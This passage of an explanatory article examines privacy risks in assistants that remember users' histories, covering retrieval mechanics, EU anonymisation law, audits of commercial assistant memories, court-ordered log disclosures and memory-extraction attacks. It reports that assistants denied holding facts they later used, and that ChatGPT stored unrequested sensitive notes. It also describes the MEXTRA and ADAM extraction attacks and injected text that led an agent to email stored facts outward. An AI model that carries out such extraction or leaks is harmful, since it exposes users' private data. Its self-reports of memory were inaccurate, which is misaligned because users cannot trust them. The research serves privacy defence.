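# Privacy risks of personalising language models from users' histories, and what anonymising or structuring the data does about them

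## How a model is personalised from a user's history, and what "anonymous" means

Personalising a language model means using information about a user to adapt the model's replies to them. If an assistant has a night-shift nurse's working hours, for example, it can give her a meal plan that starts in the late afternoon. Those hours usually come from her past questions, the replies she received, or notes that software derived from both. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all carry such information from one session to the next, as *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and most assistants do so by default.

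Such a store exposes the user to several risks. Someone may get the assistant to output the stored history. Anyone who reads it may infer things the user never wrote, or identify the user even after their name has been deleted. Replies that fit the user closely can also reveal the information they draw on. Researchers have proposed remedies including deleting names, having a model rephrase the text, condensing the history into a short profile, keeping it on the user's own device and adding random noise. Each reduces some of the risks from some observers, but usually makes the replies fit the user less well. A claim that the data are "anonymous" therefore means little unless it specifies who cannot identify the user.

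### From a stored exchange to a personalised reply

A language model retains nothing between calls. Answering a question doesn't change its weights (the numbers set during training), and OpenAI's developer documentation, in *Conversation state*, describes each request as "independent and stateless". Even within a single conversation, the software around the model has to resend the earlier messages with each new one. So when an assistant brings up something from last month, a program has stored text, or something computed from it, and put it into the model's input.

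Take a fictional user, Ruth Ansell, a nurse in Tarnley, a town of 50,000 people. Her assistant holds three exchanges, about a shift rota, a medical question and a letter to her landlord. Her side of them reads:

> I'm a nurse on the renal ward at Tarnley General. I have nights Monday to Wednesday and an early shift on Friday. When should I sleep if I collect my son from Oakfield Primary at three every day?

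> I started on levothyroxine a month ago and I can't sleep after nights. Could the tablets be the reason?

> Write to my landlord, Mr Petrie, about the mould in my son's room at 14 Quay Street. Sign it Ruth Ansell.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) sets out in symbols what happens to records like these. The software logs each exchange as a pair (qᵢ, sᵢ), where qᵢ is the user's query and sᵢ the system's response. The memory M is the collection of all such pairs. (Some systems also derive a profile from the pairs at this stage, of which more below.) When a new query q arrives, a similarity function f(q, qᵢ) gives every stored query a score for how closely it resembles the new one. The system ranks the scores and takes the k best pairs, a step known as retrieval:

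E(q, M) = { (qᵢ, sᵢ) in M : f(q, qᵢ) is among the k highest scores }

E(q, M) is simply the handful of stored pairs that made the cut. The software places them between its standing instructions C and the new query, and the model generates its response s from the joined text:

s = LLM( C ‖ E(q, M) ‖ q )

The sign ‖ means "followed by". Afterwards the system may write the new pair (q, s) back into M, from which it may be selected for later inputs. If the reply was based on an old record, the new record can therefore contain content from the old one.

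The records retrieved for a query depend on the similarity function f and the number of records k. One common choice for f is edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another, where fewer changes mean greater similarity. Another is cosine similarity, for which a small model converts each query into a vector, a long list of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so queries with similar meanings score high even if they share no words. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* studies an agent of each kind. EHRAgent, which answers clinicians' questions about health records, ranks by edit distance and retrieves four records, while the online-shopping version of RAP ranks by cosine similarity and retrieves three.

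A third option is plain keyword search, in which rare words count for more than common ones. In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a keyword search system in which the model picks the search terms itself, over at most four rounds. Each round returns the five best-matching turns plus two turns on either side of each match, so one round can give the model up to 25 turns of old conversation.

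Suppose Ruth now asks what she can cook ahead for this week's nights. With k = 2, a keyword score ranks the rota and the medical question, which both mention nights, above the landlord letter. The model therefore receives her medication along with a request for recipes. Retrieval limits how much of a history each call exposes, but it selects entries by their similarity to the request, regardless of how sensitive they are.

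### The forms the stored material can take

The memory need not hold Ruth's own words. Here is the same history in three other versions.

| Version | What the memory holds |
|---|---|
| Redacted text | "I'm a nurse on the renal ward at (HOSPITAL). I have nights Monday to Wednesday and an early shift on Friday. When should I sleep if I collect my son from (SCHOOL) at three every day?" / "I started on levothyroxine a month ago and I can't sleep after nights. Could the tablets be the reason?" / "Write to my landlord, (NAME), about the mould in my son's room at (ADDRESS). Sign it (NAME)." |
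| Summary | The user is a nurse who works nights, has a young son and rents a home with a mould problem. Takes medication for an underactive thyroid and sleeps badly. |
| Fields | occupation: nurse; shifts: nights; children: one, primary school; housing: tenant; health: thyroid condition, poor sleep |

Redaction leaves the medical question unchanged because it contains no name, place or number to mask. The summary and the fields omit the ward, the school run and the street, but they add a diagnosis that Ruth never wrote. She mentioned levothyroxine tablets, and the program that condensed her history inferred an underactive thyroid, because doctors prescribe the drug mostly for that condition. A derived profile (anything computed from a history to stand in for it) can be shorter than the original yet more explicit.

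Real systems structure the material much further. Li and colleagues survey several of them. Mem0 extracts short entries and stores them as vectors, A-Mem keeps linked notes, Zep and GraphRAG build graphs that connect people, things and events, and RAPTOR builds a tree by repeatedly summarising its own summaries. Other designs do not store the history as text. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) represents each user's history as a compact matrix of numbers, from which the system draws a different input for each query.

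A single vector can also represent a whole person. Kim, Shin and Kim (2025), in *Personalized Language Models via Privacy-Preserving Evolutionary Model Merging*, compute one by encoding each of the n items hᵢ in a user's history and taking the average, e = (1/n) Σ E(hᵢ), where E is now the encoding model. They use these vectors to find similar users. Finally, a developer can train a small set of extra weights on one user's data and load them whenever that user is active. The history is then stored in the model's weights, where nobody can read it directly.

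Kim and colleagues also compared several of these forms on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks, with 100 test users and Llama-2-7b as the base model. When tagging films as a given user would, the model was right 34.8% of the time without personalisation, 42.8% with one item retrieved from the user's history, 47.0% with a written summary of the user, and 49.0% with both. Weights trained on the user's own data gave 46.3%. The ranking was different when the model had to guess which of two papers a user would cite. There, the summary raised accuracy slightly, from 60.8% to 64.0%, while weights trained on the user's data lowered it to 56.0%. A short profile can evidently provide much of the benefit of personalisation, at least where the task depends on broad tastes.

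On about 2,800 questions that tested exact recall of facts from long records, however, Li and colleagues' search over unmodified logs averaged 58.2%, against 53.2% for HippoRAG 2, the best of the structured memories, and 25.1% for Mem0. They took the competitors' scores from an earlier benchmark paper, though all the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini. The test measures recall, so it is weak evidence about whether a reply suits its reader, but it does give developers a reason to keep the original wording. Li and colleagues argue that condensing a record always means guessing which details will be needed before anyone knows the question. For Ruth, losing some of those details may be the main benefit of condensing.

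### Who might be looking

The first party to consider is the provider that runs the assistant, including its staff. Unless the memory stays on the user's device, the provider holds all of it. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, Salemi and Zamani (2026) treat the provider as untrusted. Their argument is relevant to every derived profile: if a disguised version is still good enough to personalise replies, the provider can ask it its own questions at any time, without the user's involvement. For example, the provider could use fields like Ruth's to find which of its users have a chronic illness.

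When people share a system, one user's data can reach another. EHRAgent serves clinicians, and in the experiments every request draws on a single memory of earlier queries. If Tarnley General ran an assistant like that for its staff, a colleague's query could pull Ruth's record into the model's input. Giving each account a separate memory prevents this, but some designs create a similar risk through the model's weights. Kim and colleagues build one user's model by merging weights that other people trained on their private data. Because of this risk, they measure how closely the merged model's output resembles those people's output.

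Outside parties the assistant deals with on the user's behalf can also learn some of what is in its memory. If the assistant writes to Mr Petrie and mentions that the tenant has a health condition to make the letter more persuasive, he learns something from the memory without having access to it. An observer may be able to infer parts of the user's profile even if the assistant never states them. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) studies the recovery of a hidden profile from how a personalised agent behaves.

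The last group is the people who receive a copy, by agreement or otherwise. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, lists examples in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), including rogue employees, investigative journalists, police and intelligence agencies, unethical companies and criminals. It also lists partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours. These people rarely get hold of the data, but they know things that a stranger doesn't, and a colleague of Ruth's might identify her from a glance at the redacted rota.

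### Three ways for the store to do harm

Record extraction means getting a system to output stored items that the person asking should not see. The attacker in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* cannot read the memory directly and can only send queries. Each query can extract at most the k records retrieved into the model's input, so the attacker sends many different queries to reach different parts of the memory. Success is measured by the number of distinct stored queries extracted. Record extraction is a failure of access control, so redacting or summarising the stored text does not prevent it and only makes the extracted records less informative.

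Attribute inference means deducing a personal fact that the user never stated. Ruth's thyroid condition is easy to infer, while her approximate age and income would be harder. The observer may be someone who is allowed to read the text.

Re-identification means linking data without a name to the person it came from. A direct identifier, such as a name or email address, is normally enough on its own. Indirect identifiers, such as a town, a job or an age, have to be combined, but a few can be enough. Suppose (the figures are invented) that thirty nurses work on Ruth's ward, that ten of them have a child at primary school, and that three of those ten rent their homes. Redaction leaves all these details in the text, so a reader who knows the ward could narrow 50,000 townspeople to three candidates, and anyone who has seen the night rota could pick out Ruth.

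### What "anonymous" means in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous information, so a company that can show that a user's history is anonymous may use it far more freely. On 7 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation to update an opinion from 2014. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October as the end of the public consultation.

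The draft defines "identify" broadly. To identify someone is to distinguish them from others in a given context so that it becomes possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. In one of the EDPB's examples, an advertising firm identifies visitors by a code computed from their device settings and chooses adverts accordingly. The EDPB also treats a dataset as plainly not anonymous if someone clearly uses it to evaluate, treat or influence a specific individual. Fitting replies to one account looks very much like treating a specific individual in a particular way. If so, a memory in active use is personal data in the hands of the provider that uses it, whether it contains Ruth's five fields or her letters. Claims of anonymity can then apply only to other parties, such as recipients of a copy, or to the provider once it has cut the link to the account and stopped personalising.

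For those cases, the EDPB gives three tests: roughly, whether a person can be singled out, whether records can be linked, and whether facts can be inferred.

No Record Isolation requires that the data contain no unique combination of attribute values belonging to a single individual. The 2014 opinion called this requirement "No Singling Out", according to McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*. The EDPB defines a "record" as everything in the data known to relate to the same individual. For an assistant, that is the entire history under one account, and a longer record is more likely to be unique. Ruth's three exchanges almost certainly fail the requirement if they are stored together. If they were mixed with thousands of other people's exchanges and nothing linked them, each would be more likely to pass, but no system could personalise from them because it wouldn't know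 which were hers.

According to a summary by the law firm William Fry, *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, data fail the No Linkage test if someone can connect a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset. The EDPB expects data to pass when nobody has recorded the information elsewhere and it does not correlate with similar information about the same person. Its example is answers to an opinion survey without demographic details. Ruth's rota fails the test for anyone with access to the hospital's staffing system.

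No Inference requires that nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific and meaningful. Specific means that it concerns one identifiable person. Meaningful means, in addition, that it could affect that person's rights and interests, that it relies on the data in question, and that general knowledge would not have supplied it. That nurses on nights often sleep badly is general knowledge, and applying it to Ruth breaches nothing. That she has a thyroid condition comes from her record. Where the origin is unclear, the EDPB suggests drawing the inference twice, once from data that include the person's records and once from data produced without them. An inference that works equally well both times does not depend on the person. (Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee usually achieved by adding noise, rests on much the same comparison.)

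Data that pass all three tests count as anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis, because a record can be unique without anyone being able to tie it to a person. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. It can be insignificant because identification is impossible, because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or because the law forbids it. The EDPB does not count a contractual ban as a legal prohibition, and it cautions against arguing that nobody would be motivated to try. It also expects AI, and AI agents especially, to further reduce the time and cost of re-identification. It recommends that holders of anonymised data reassess them periodically, since a redacted history can lose its anonymity even if its text stays the same.

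Pseudonymised data are a separate category, which the GDPR defines, as reproduced in ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation*, as data that nobody can attribute to a specific person without additional information, provided the holder keeps that information separately and protects it. Typically, a code replaces each name, and the key linking codes to names is stored securely. In EDPS v SRB, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether such data remain personal for someone without the key.

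The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could trace back, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled the EDPS's decision.

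The CJEU set that judgment aside and sent the case back. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), reports three findings that also apply to stored conversations. A personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it, so there is no need to examine its content, purpose or effect to establish that it relates to them. Pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If the coding really prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the duty to inform people about recipients is judged from the position of whoever collected the data, at the time of collection. The case arose under the regulation for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) says the reasoning applies equally to the GDPR, which defines personal data in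 essentially the same way.

Suppose Ruth's provider replaces her account name with a code and sends her redacted exchanges to a firm of analysts. The provider must tell her about the recipient, whether or not the analysts can identify her. If the analysts work on the provider's instructions, the EDPB would treat the data as personal for both, because it would judge them from the provider's side. If the analysts act independently, whether the data are personal for them depends on the means they are reasonably likely to use to identify her, which include hiring someone more skilled. Locking away the key to the code only partly prevents identification, because the conversation itself can identify her. A reader with the right knowledge could recognise her from mentions of a ward, a rota and a school run almost as easily as by using the key.

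The GDPR's text may still change. The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) that the EU's member states had agreed a negotiating position in October 2026. It would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data but add wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person counts as identifiable. The member states had yet to negotiate with the European Parliament.

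## What assistants store, who can reach it and whether it can be deleted

The contents of Ruth's records depend on how her provider built the memory. OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice in about two years. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, the first version appeared in April 2024 and kept a list of short notes called saved memories. ChatGPT wrote these notes during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a July trip to Singapore. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through many past chats and writes up what may be useful later, without any request. The version that began to replace the old list in June 2026 relies on dreaming and shows users the result as a page of prose. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the page sorts details under headings such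 as work, hobbies and travel.

One of OpenAI's arguments for the change is that saved notes go out of date. Under the old system, a note that a user was going to Singapore in July could stay unchanged all year. After the trip, Dreaming rewrites the note to record that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. This improves restaurant suggestions, but it also turns the memory from a list of plans into a dated record of where the user has been.

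OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, updated in October 2026, lists the sources that ChatGPT's memory can draw on: past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. If Ruth connected her email, ChatGPT could draw on a pharmacy's reminder about her tablets even if she had never mentioned them in a chat. ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word its web searches, which can send some of those details to a search engine. Temporary chats don't create or update memories, but they can use existing ones unless the user opts out at the start.

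Users can read and correct the summary page, and ChatGPT sometimes lists a reply's sources below it. OpenAI warns that neither is complete, and that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary".

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) reports that Replika, a companion chatbot from Luka, and Microsoft's Copilot also keep memories by default. The makers of Replika, Copilot, Gemini and Claude do not publish how these assistants' memories work, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from testing.

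### What ChatGPT writes down about people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the memories, or notes, that ChatGPT had saved about real users. Its 80 participants were recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and each had at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of active use. They used their right under the GDPR to request a copy of their data from OpenAI, then donated the files. The researchers searched the files for the log line that ChatGPT's note-taking tool leaves whenever it saves something, and traced each note back to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 notes, from 65 of the 80 people.

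Only 84 of those notes (4%) followed a message with wording such as "remember", "save" or "note that". ChatGPT wrote the other 96% unprompted. A keyword search can miss requests in unusual wording, and perhaps in other languages, which 30 of the 65 people mostly used. But it would have to miss a great many for users to have requested most of the notes. Under dreaming, the background process writes the whole summary by itself.

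The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every note using the GDPR's definitions. It marked 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, the GDPR's term for sensitive matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation. Among participants, 54% had at least one note containing special-category data and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not remember sensitive information unless the user asked it to.

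The labels are rough. Two researchers who labelled 100 notes by hand agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model only 74% of the time. The 28% is better understood as the share of notes that look personal from their text alone, and it is low by the legal standard described earlier. A note that reads "User likes Nirvana" relates to an identifiable person for as long as it is stored under that person's account, so nearly all 2,050 notes would be personal data when held by OpenAI.

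In a separate pass, GPT-4o found information about the user's state of mind in 52% of the notes. Most of these (73%) recorded desires, a category that includes preferences and goals and therefore plenty of harmless material. Others are more intimate, such as one quoted in the paper that records the user feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another that records a fear of failure over career decisions.

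Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a note also appeared somewhere in the user's history, including earlier notes. They report this as 84% of notes being grounded in the user's own words, but it is a weak test because a long history contains most common words. The overlap with the triggering message alone was 47%. GPT-4o's ratings are a better guide. It judged that 77% of the notes stated or paraphrased what the user had said, 14% followed by inference, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. So up to 23% of notes went beyond the user's words, although some of these drew on uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. In one case, ChatGPT wrote "User likes Nirvana" after someone asked for similar bands. Inferring a thyroid condition from levothyroxine is the same kind of step, with more at stake.

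The researchers also tried to prevent such notes with a tool that rewords a question before the user sends it. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They tested two versions of the tool on about 36 questions that had each produced a note. GPT-4o judged the reworded question less revealing in 94% of cases for one version and in every case for the other, and the researchers thought that about nine in ten answers remained as useful. But the comparison covered only the wording, so it did not show whether ChatGPT would still have written a note. A question stripped of everything about the user also gives an assistant nothing to personalise with later.

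### How much of the memory users can see

Donated files show what ChatGPT put on its list. Jarin and colleagues looked for what five assistants held beyond any list. They invented two users and gave each 83 personal attributes in 11 categories, from passport number and blood type to bankruptcy and drug use. The values were unusual but plausible, such as a rare chronic illness in a young adult. A model is unlikely to guess such a value, so a correct answer suggests that the account has stored it.

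A script then played these users on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. It disclosed the facts in one of two ways:

- In ordinary conversations of 10 to 14 turns, the facts came up in passing while the user asked for help with, say, an email or a budget. The user never asked the assistant to remember anything.
- In the other runs, the user pasted in a text, such as an email or some notes, that contained the facts along with words like "remember". In the next turn the user asked for a summary or a rewrite. The researchers call this stealth memory injection, because the assistant may treat a stray word in the pasted text as an instruction to store it.

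The script then questioned each account with everything intact, with only the chats deleted, and finally with the saved memory deleted too. It asked a general question about what the assistant remembered, then a direct question about each attribute. It also tried three indirect approaches: a task that required the fact, an urgent half-finished sentence for the assistant to complete, and a made-up emergency. The researchers also inspected the memory page if there was one. The audit took about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, compared the answers with the planted values and agreed with human labels on 99% of a sample of 500.

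These are the results after ordinary conversations, rounded to whole numbers.

| Assistant | Attributes found in saved memory by any method | Attributes on the visible memory page | Direct questions that revealed the value, chats deleted | Same questions, chats and memory deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 26% | 13% |
| Copilot | 40% | none | 25% | 24% |
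| Gemini | 34% | none | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 10% | 1% |

The left two columns show the share of the 83 attributes that turned up at least once. The right two columns show shares of all answers, so their numbers are lower.

Jarin and colleagues found that, averaged over five assistants, memory pages showed about 21% of the 83 attributes, while direct questions brought out about 42%. They summarise this as visible memory showing around 20% less than the assistants store, but the difference is about 20 percentage points, so the pages showed only about half of what direct questions recovered. The gap varied widely between assistants. Claude's page showed as many attributes as direct questions recovered, ChatGPT's showed 40% against 71% from direct questions, and Gemini and Copilot displayed nothing.

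The audit can't distinguish between two possible explanations for ChatGPT's gap. ChatGPT may keep a hidden profile, which would fit OpenAI's warning that its summary is incomplete. Or the deleted chats may not yet have disappeared from whatever the assistant searches.

Pasted text increased storage in four of the five assistants, while Replika stored less. Copilot went from storing 40% of the attributes to 65%, Claude from 31% to 47% and Gemini from 34% to 45%. ChatGPT, already high, gained about four points. Claude stored no direct identifiers after ordinary conversations but stored half of them after pasted text, including email addresses, phone numbers and legal names. Someone who pastes in a clinic letter just to get a summary may also leave a lasting record of their medication.

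An assistant's denial was also poor evidence that it had stored nothing. With all memory switched on, Copilot did not reveal a planted age in reply to a direct question, an urgent sentence or an emergency, but it used the age when a task called for it. Replika gave no health details in reply to direct questions but gave them every time a task needed them.

### What deletion removes

Suppose Ruth wants to remove information about her thyroid from ChatGPT. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then check the memory summary, their other chats (including archived ones), their files and any connected apps. Deleting the information from one of these places may not delete it from the others.

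Memories can outlast deleted chats. OpenAI states that deleting a chat does not automatically delete a saved memory that came from it. It is less explicit about the newer summary, which it lists among the places to clean. This implies that a fact may remain there after the chat is deleted, but OpenAI doesn't state that this happens or for how long.

If Ruth deletes the summary and turns memory off, her past chats remain, and ChatGPT may derive the same facts from them if she turns memory back on. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes replies refer to a fact less often but does not delete it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. When a user switches off the use of past chats, OpenAI schedules what it has derived from them for deletion within 30 days.

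Jarin and colleagues tested the deletion controls by following the providers' instructions, deleting both chats and memory, waiting 48 hours and asking again. All five assistants still revealed some planted facts under at least one kind of questioning. ChatGPT did worst, with its disclosure rate on direct questions falling only from 35% to 27% for facts shared in ordinary conversations and from 46% to 28% for facts in pasted text. It still disclosed a work-visa approval, ulcerative colitis and an estrangement from parents, which are too specific to be lucky guesses.

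The evidence for the other assistants is weaker. Claude's 1% comes to about three answers in 500. Using unusual values rules out a lucky guess at a rare diagnosis, but not at gender or marital status, and the researchers report no comparison with accounts that never received the facts. Copilot's rate barely changed after ordinary conversations, from 25% to 24%, but fell from 33% to 2% after pasted text. That looks more like a delay or a fault in one set of runs than a consistent practice of keeping everything. In Gemini, the option to delete saved memories was missing, so the researchers could only delete the account's activity.

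The main caveat to these numbers is the 48-hour wait. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to delete data, so the test can't distinguish data that the provider deletes slowly from data that it never deletes. The difference may not matter much to someone who clears an account before handing it to a family member.

The audit has other limits. It tested two invented users on free accounts, and it ran in the weeks after OpenAI announced in June that it would move free users to the new memory "over the coming weeks". The ChatGPT figures may therefore mix two memory designs.

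### How the contents get out

An assistant that can act for its user may itself send remembered information to outsiders. Jarin and colleagues tested this with Gemini, the only one of the five assistants that sent emails on its own in their trials. They loaded the accounts with pasted text, kept all memory on, and prompted Gemini to write to an outside address. They counted a fact as leaked if it reached the recipient without having appeared in the current session, since it could then only have come from memory. That happened in 31.9% of cases, and 59 of the 83 attributes (71%) leaked at least once. Direct identifiers leaked less often, at 10%, but the leaked facts included a home address, a mother's maiden name, a student visa and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, assuming that an attacker could plant similar wording in a web page or an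 email. The test therefore shows that such a leak is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens to ordinary users.

Users publish some conversations themselves. ChatGPT can turn a chat into a link that anyone can open, and in July 2025 Fast Company reported that thousands of these chats were appearing in Google's search results. The users had ticked a box that made their chats discoverable, and OpenAI removed the option within days. OpenAI now leaves the list of memory sources out of shared links, but personalised replies in the shared chat can still contain remembered facts.

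Providers also pay people to read conversations and rate the answers. In August 2025, Business Insider reported that contract workers who did this for Meta had seen users' names, phone numbers and email addresses.

Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and adverts it shows them, except in some places such as the EU and the UK. This doesn't require a human to read the chats or the advertiser to receive any of their text. But under the EDPB's broad definition of identification, choosing an advert for a particular person already identifies them.

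Security failures can also expose stored chats. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat history.

Court orders have exposed far more conversations than that. The largest known case is the copyright suit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers want users' conversations as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI writes in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it fought this demand and "restored our users’ control over their private chats".

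In a motion for sanctions, the publishers suing OpenAI, by contrast, accuse it of continuing to delete logs after the order and of destroying billions of them since the suit began, including chats that users had deleted (News Plaintiffs, 2026). If the publishers' account is accurate, deleting a chat in ChatGPT does eventually destroy the conversation, though facts that the memory took from it may remain.

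The parties then disputed which of the remaining logs OpenAI should hand over. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. She considered users' privacy and found three protections sufficient: the sample had been cut down from tens of billions of logs, identifying details would be removed, and a standing order restricts what the parties may do with evidence. District Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI complains that the judge and the Times both relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its own users' conversations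 in another case.

The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and enterprise customers' chats, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Anderson Kill.

OpenAI delivered the logs in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions to remove identifying details. At a hearing on 15 January, Wang put that at over a thousand per conversation. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that she called it "frankly mindboggling". She told the company to redo the work with lighter redaction. By News Plaintiffs' account she also called the data "unusable", and OpenAI delivered a less redacted version a week later. Lighter redaction makes the conversations readable again, including the indirect identifiers in them.

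How much that matters depends on who reads the logs. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, lawyers rated the risk of re-identification in this case as almost non-existent, and one couldn't imagine the publishers' lawyers attempting it. The protective order also bars the publishers' lawyers from passing the logs on or using them commercially. The assessment is probably right about these readers, but it relies on their motives, which the EDPB cautions against, and it doesn't cover a leak from their systems.

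In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs in addition to the 20 million conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. In July the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, arguing that deletions and substitutions had skewed the sample. The suit was still pending in November 2026.

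## Extracting stored records through the assistant

The publishers needed a court order to see ChatGPT's logs, but some attackers can get stored records using only the assistant. Retrieval puts these records into the model's input, and a model can repeat any part of its input in its reply. A developer can add an instruction not to disclose the records, but the reply also depends on the request, and a carefully worded request sometimes overrides the instruction.

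A stored record leaks through the assistant only if the system retrieves it and the model then outputs it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, call these two steps internal exposure and external leakage. A defence can stop an attacker by blocking either step.

### Asking the assistant for its memory

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* tests an attack called MEXTRA (Memory EXTRaction Attack) on EHRAgent, the clinicians' assistant, and the online-shopping version of RAP. Both agents were built on GPT-4o and held 200 records each. GPT-4 wrote many varied requests for the attack. Each request had to single out the retrieved records from the rest of a long input and ask for them in a form the agent could produce. The form matters because EHRAgent answers by writing and running code, while RAP takes actions on a web page.

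With 30 requests, MEXTRA recovered 50 different private queries from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP, or 25% and 13% of the two memories. EHRAgent's k is 4 and RAP's is 3, so 30 requests could have brought out at most 120 and 90 records. The researchers' efficiency measure divides the number of recovered queries by that maximum:

efficiency = recovered queries / (requests × k)

EHRAgent: 50 / (30 × 4) = 0.42

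RAP: 26 / (30 × 3) = 0.29

An attacker who got a new record from every place in the input would score 1. MEXTRA scored lower because some requests failed and some of the records were repeats. Repeats become more common as the attacker collects more records, so another 30 requests would probably yield fewer new records than the first 30.

Attackers also extracted more records when the agent had a larger memory or retrieved more records per query, settings that developers may well choose to make replies fit better. Agents that ranked records by edit distance leaked more than agents that used cosine similarity, probably because an attacker can reach different records under edit distance just by changing the form of a request, whereas cosine similarity responds mainly to a change of subject. Attackers who knew which measure the agent used could tailor their requests to it, and recovered more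 records than those who knew only what the agent was for.

Later attacks adapt to the assistant's replies. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one called ADAM, which uses each reply to refine the next request and so gradually maps the assistant's memory.

Changing the model did not reduce extraction in Huang and colleagues' tests. They adapted the two MEXTRA agents to a controlled set-up, again with 200 records and 30 requests, and tried five models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen3.5-plus. In every trial, the attacker recovered everything that the system had retrieved. This result probably overstates the risk for a finished product, because the set-up was simplified, but it suggests that little prevents a determined user from obtaining a record once the system has retrieved it. With a small store of documents, the replies revealed at least one retrieved item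 in 80% to 98% of trials, but everything retrieved in no more than 21%.

### One memory per user

MEXTRA's results all depend on the agent's users sharing a memory. Sharing makes sense for EHRAgent because it uses earlier queries as worked examples when it writes new code, and a colleague's example may be as useful as one's own. Developers are still building systems that pool lessons from different users' sessions. ShareMem, from *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), shares reusable experience but keeps each person's preferences separate. Its developers say real deployments would need consent and safeguards against unintended sharing.

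Consumer assistants normally keep a separate memory for each account. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude both tie every stored memory to the user's account. Someone who sent MEXTRA's requests to either assistant from their own account would get back only their own records.

How well users' memories stay separate depends on where the developer enforces the separation. Mem0 keeps all users' memories in one physical store and filters each search by a user identifier, so the separation depends on that filter working. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study with synthetic users, which found that leaks between users came from searches of a pooled store that returned another user's entries. Splitting the store, filtering by owner or checking who owns the returned entries could each block the leak.

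All three are fixed rules that run outside the model. *AIM* (2026) also uses such a rule, applying it in the search index so that another user's search cannot return a memory marked private, however persuasive the request. But the guarantee covers only memories the system has marked as private, and *AIM* found no existing benchmark that tests whether a system sorts private memories from shared ones correctly.

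A memory pooled across users can also leak without an attacker. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary use can expose one user's information to another.

### Leaks through connected tools

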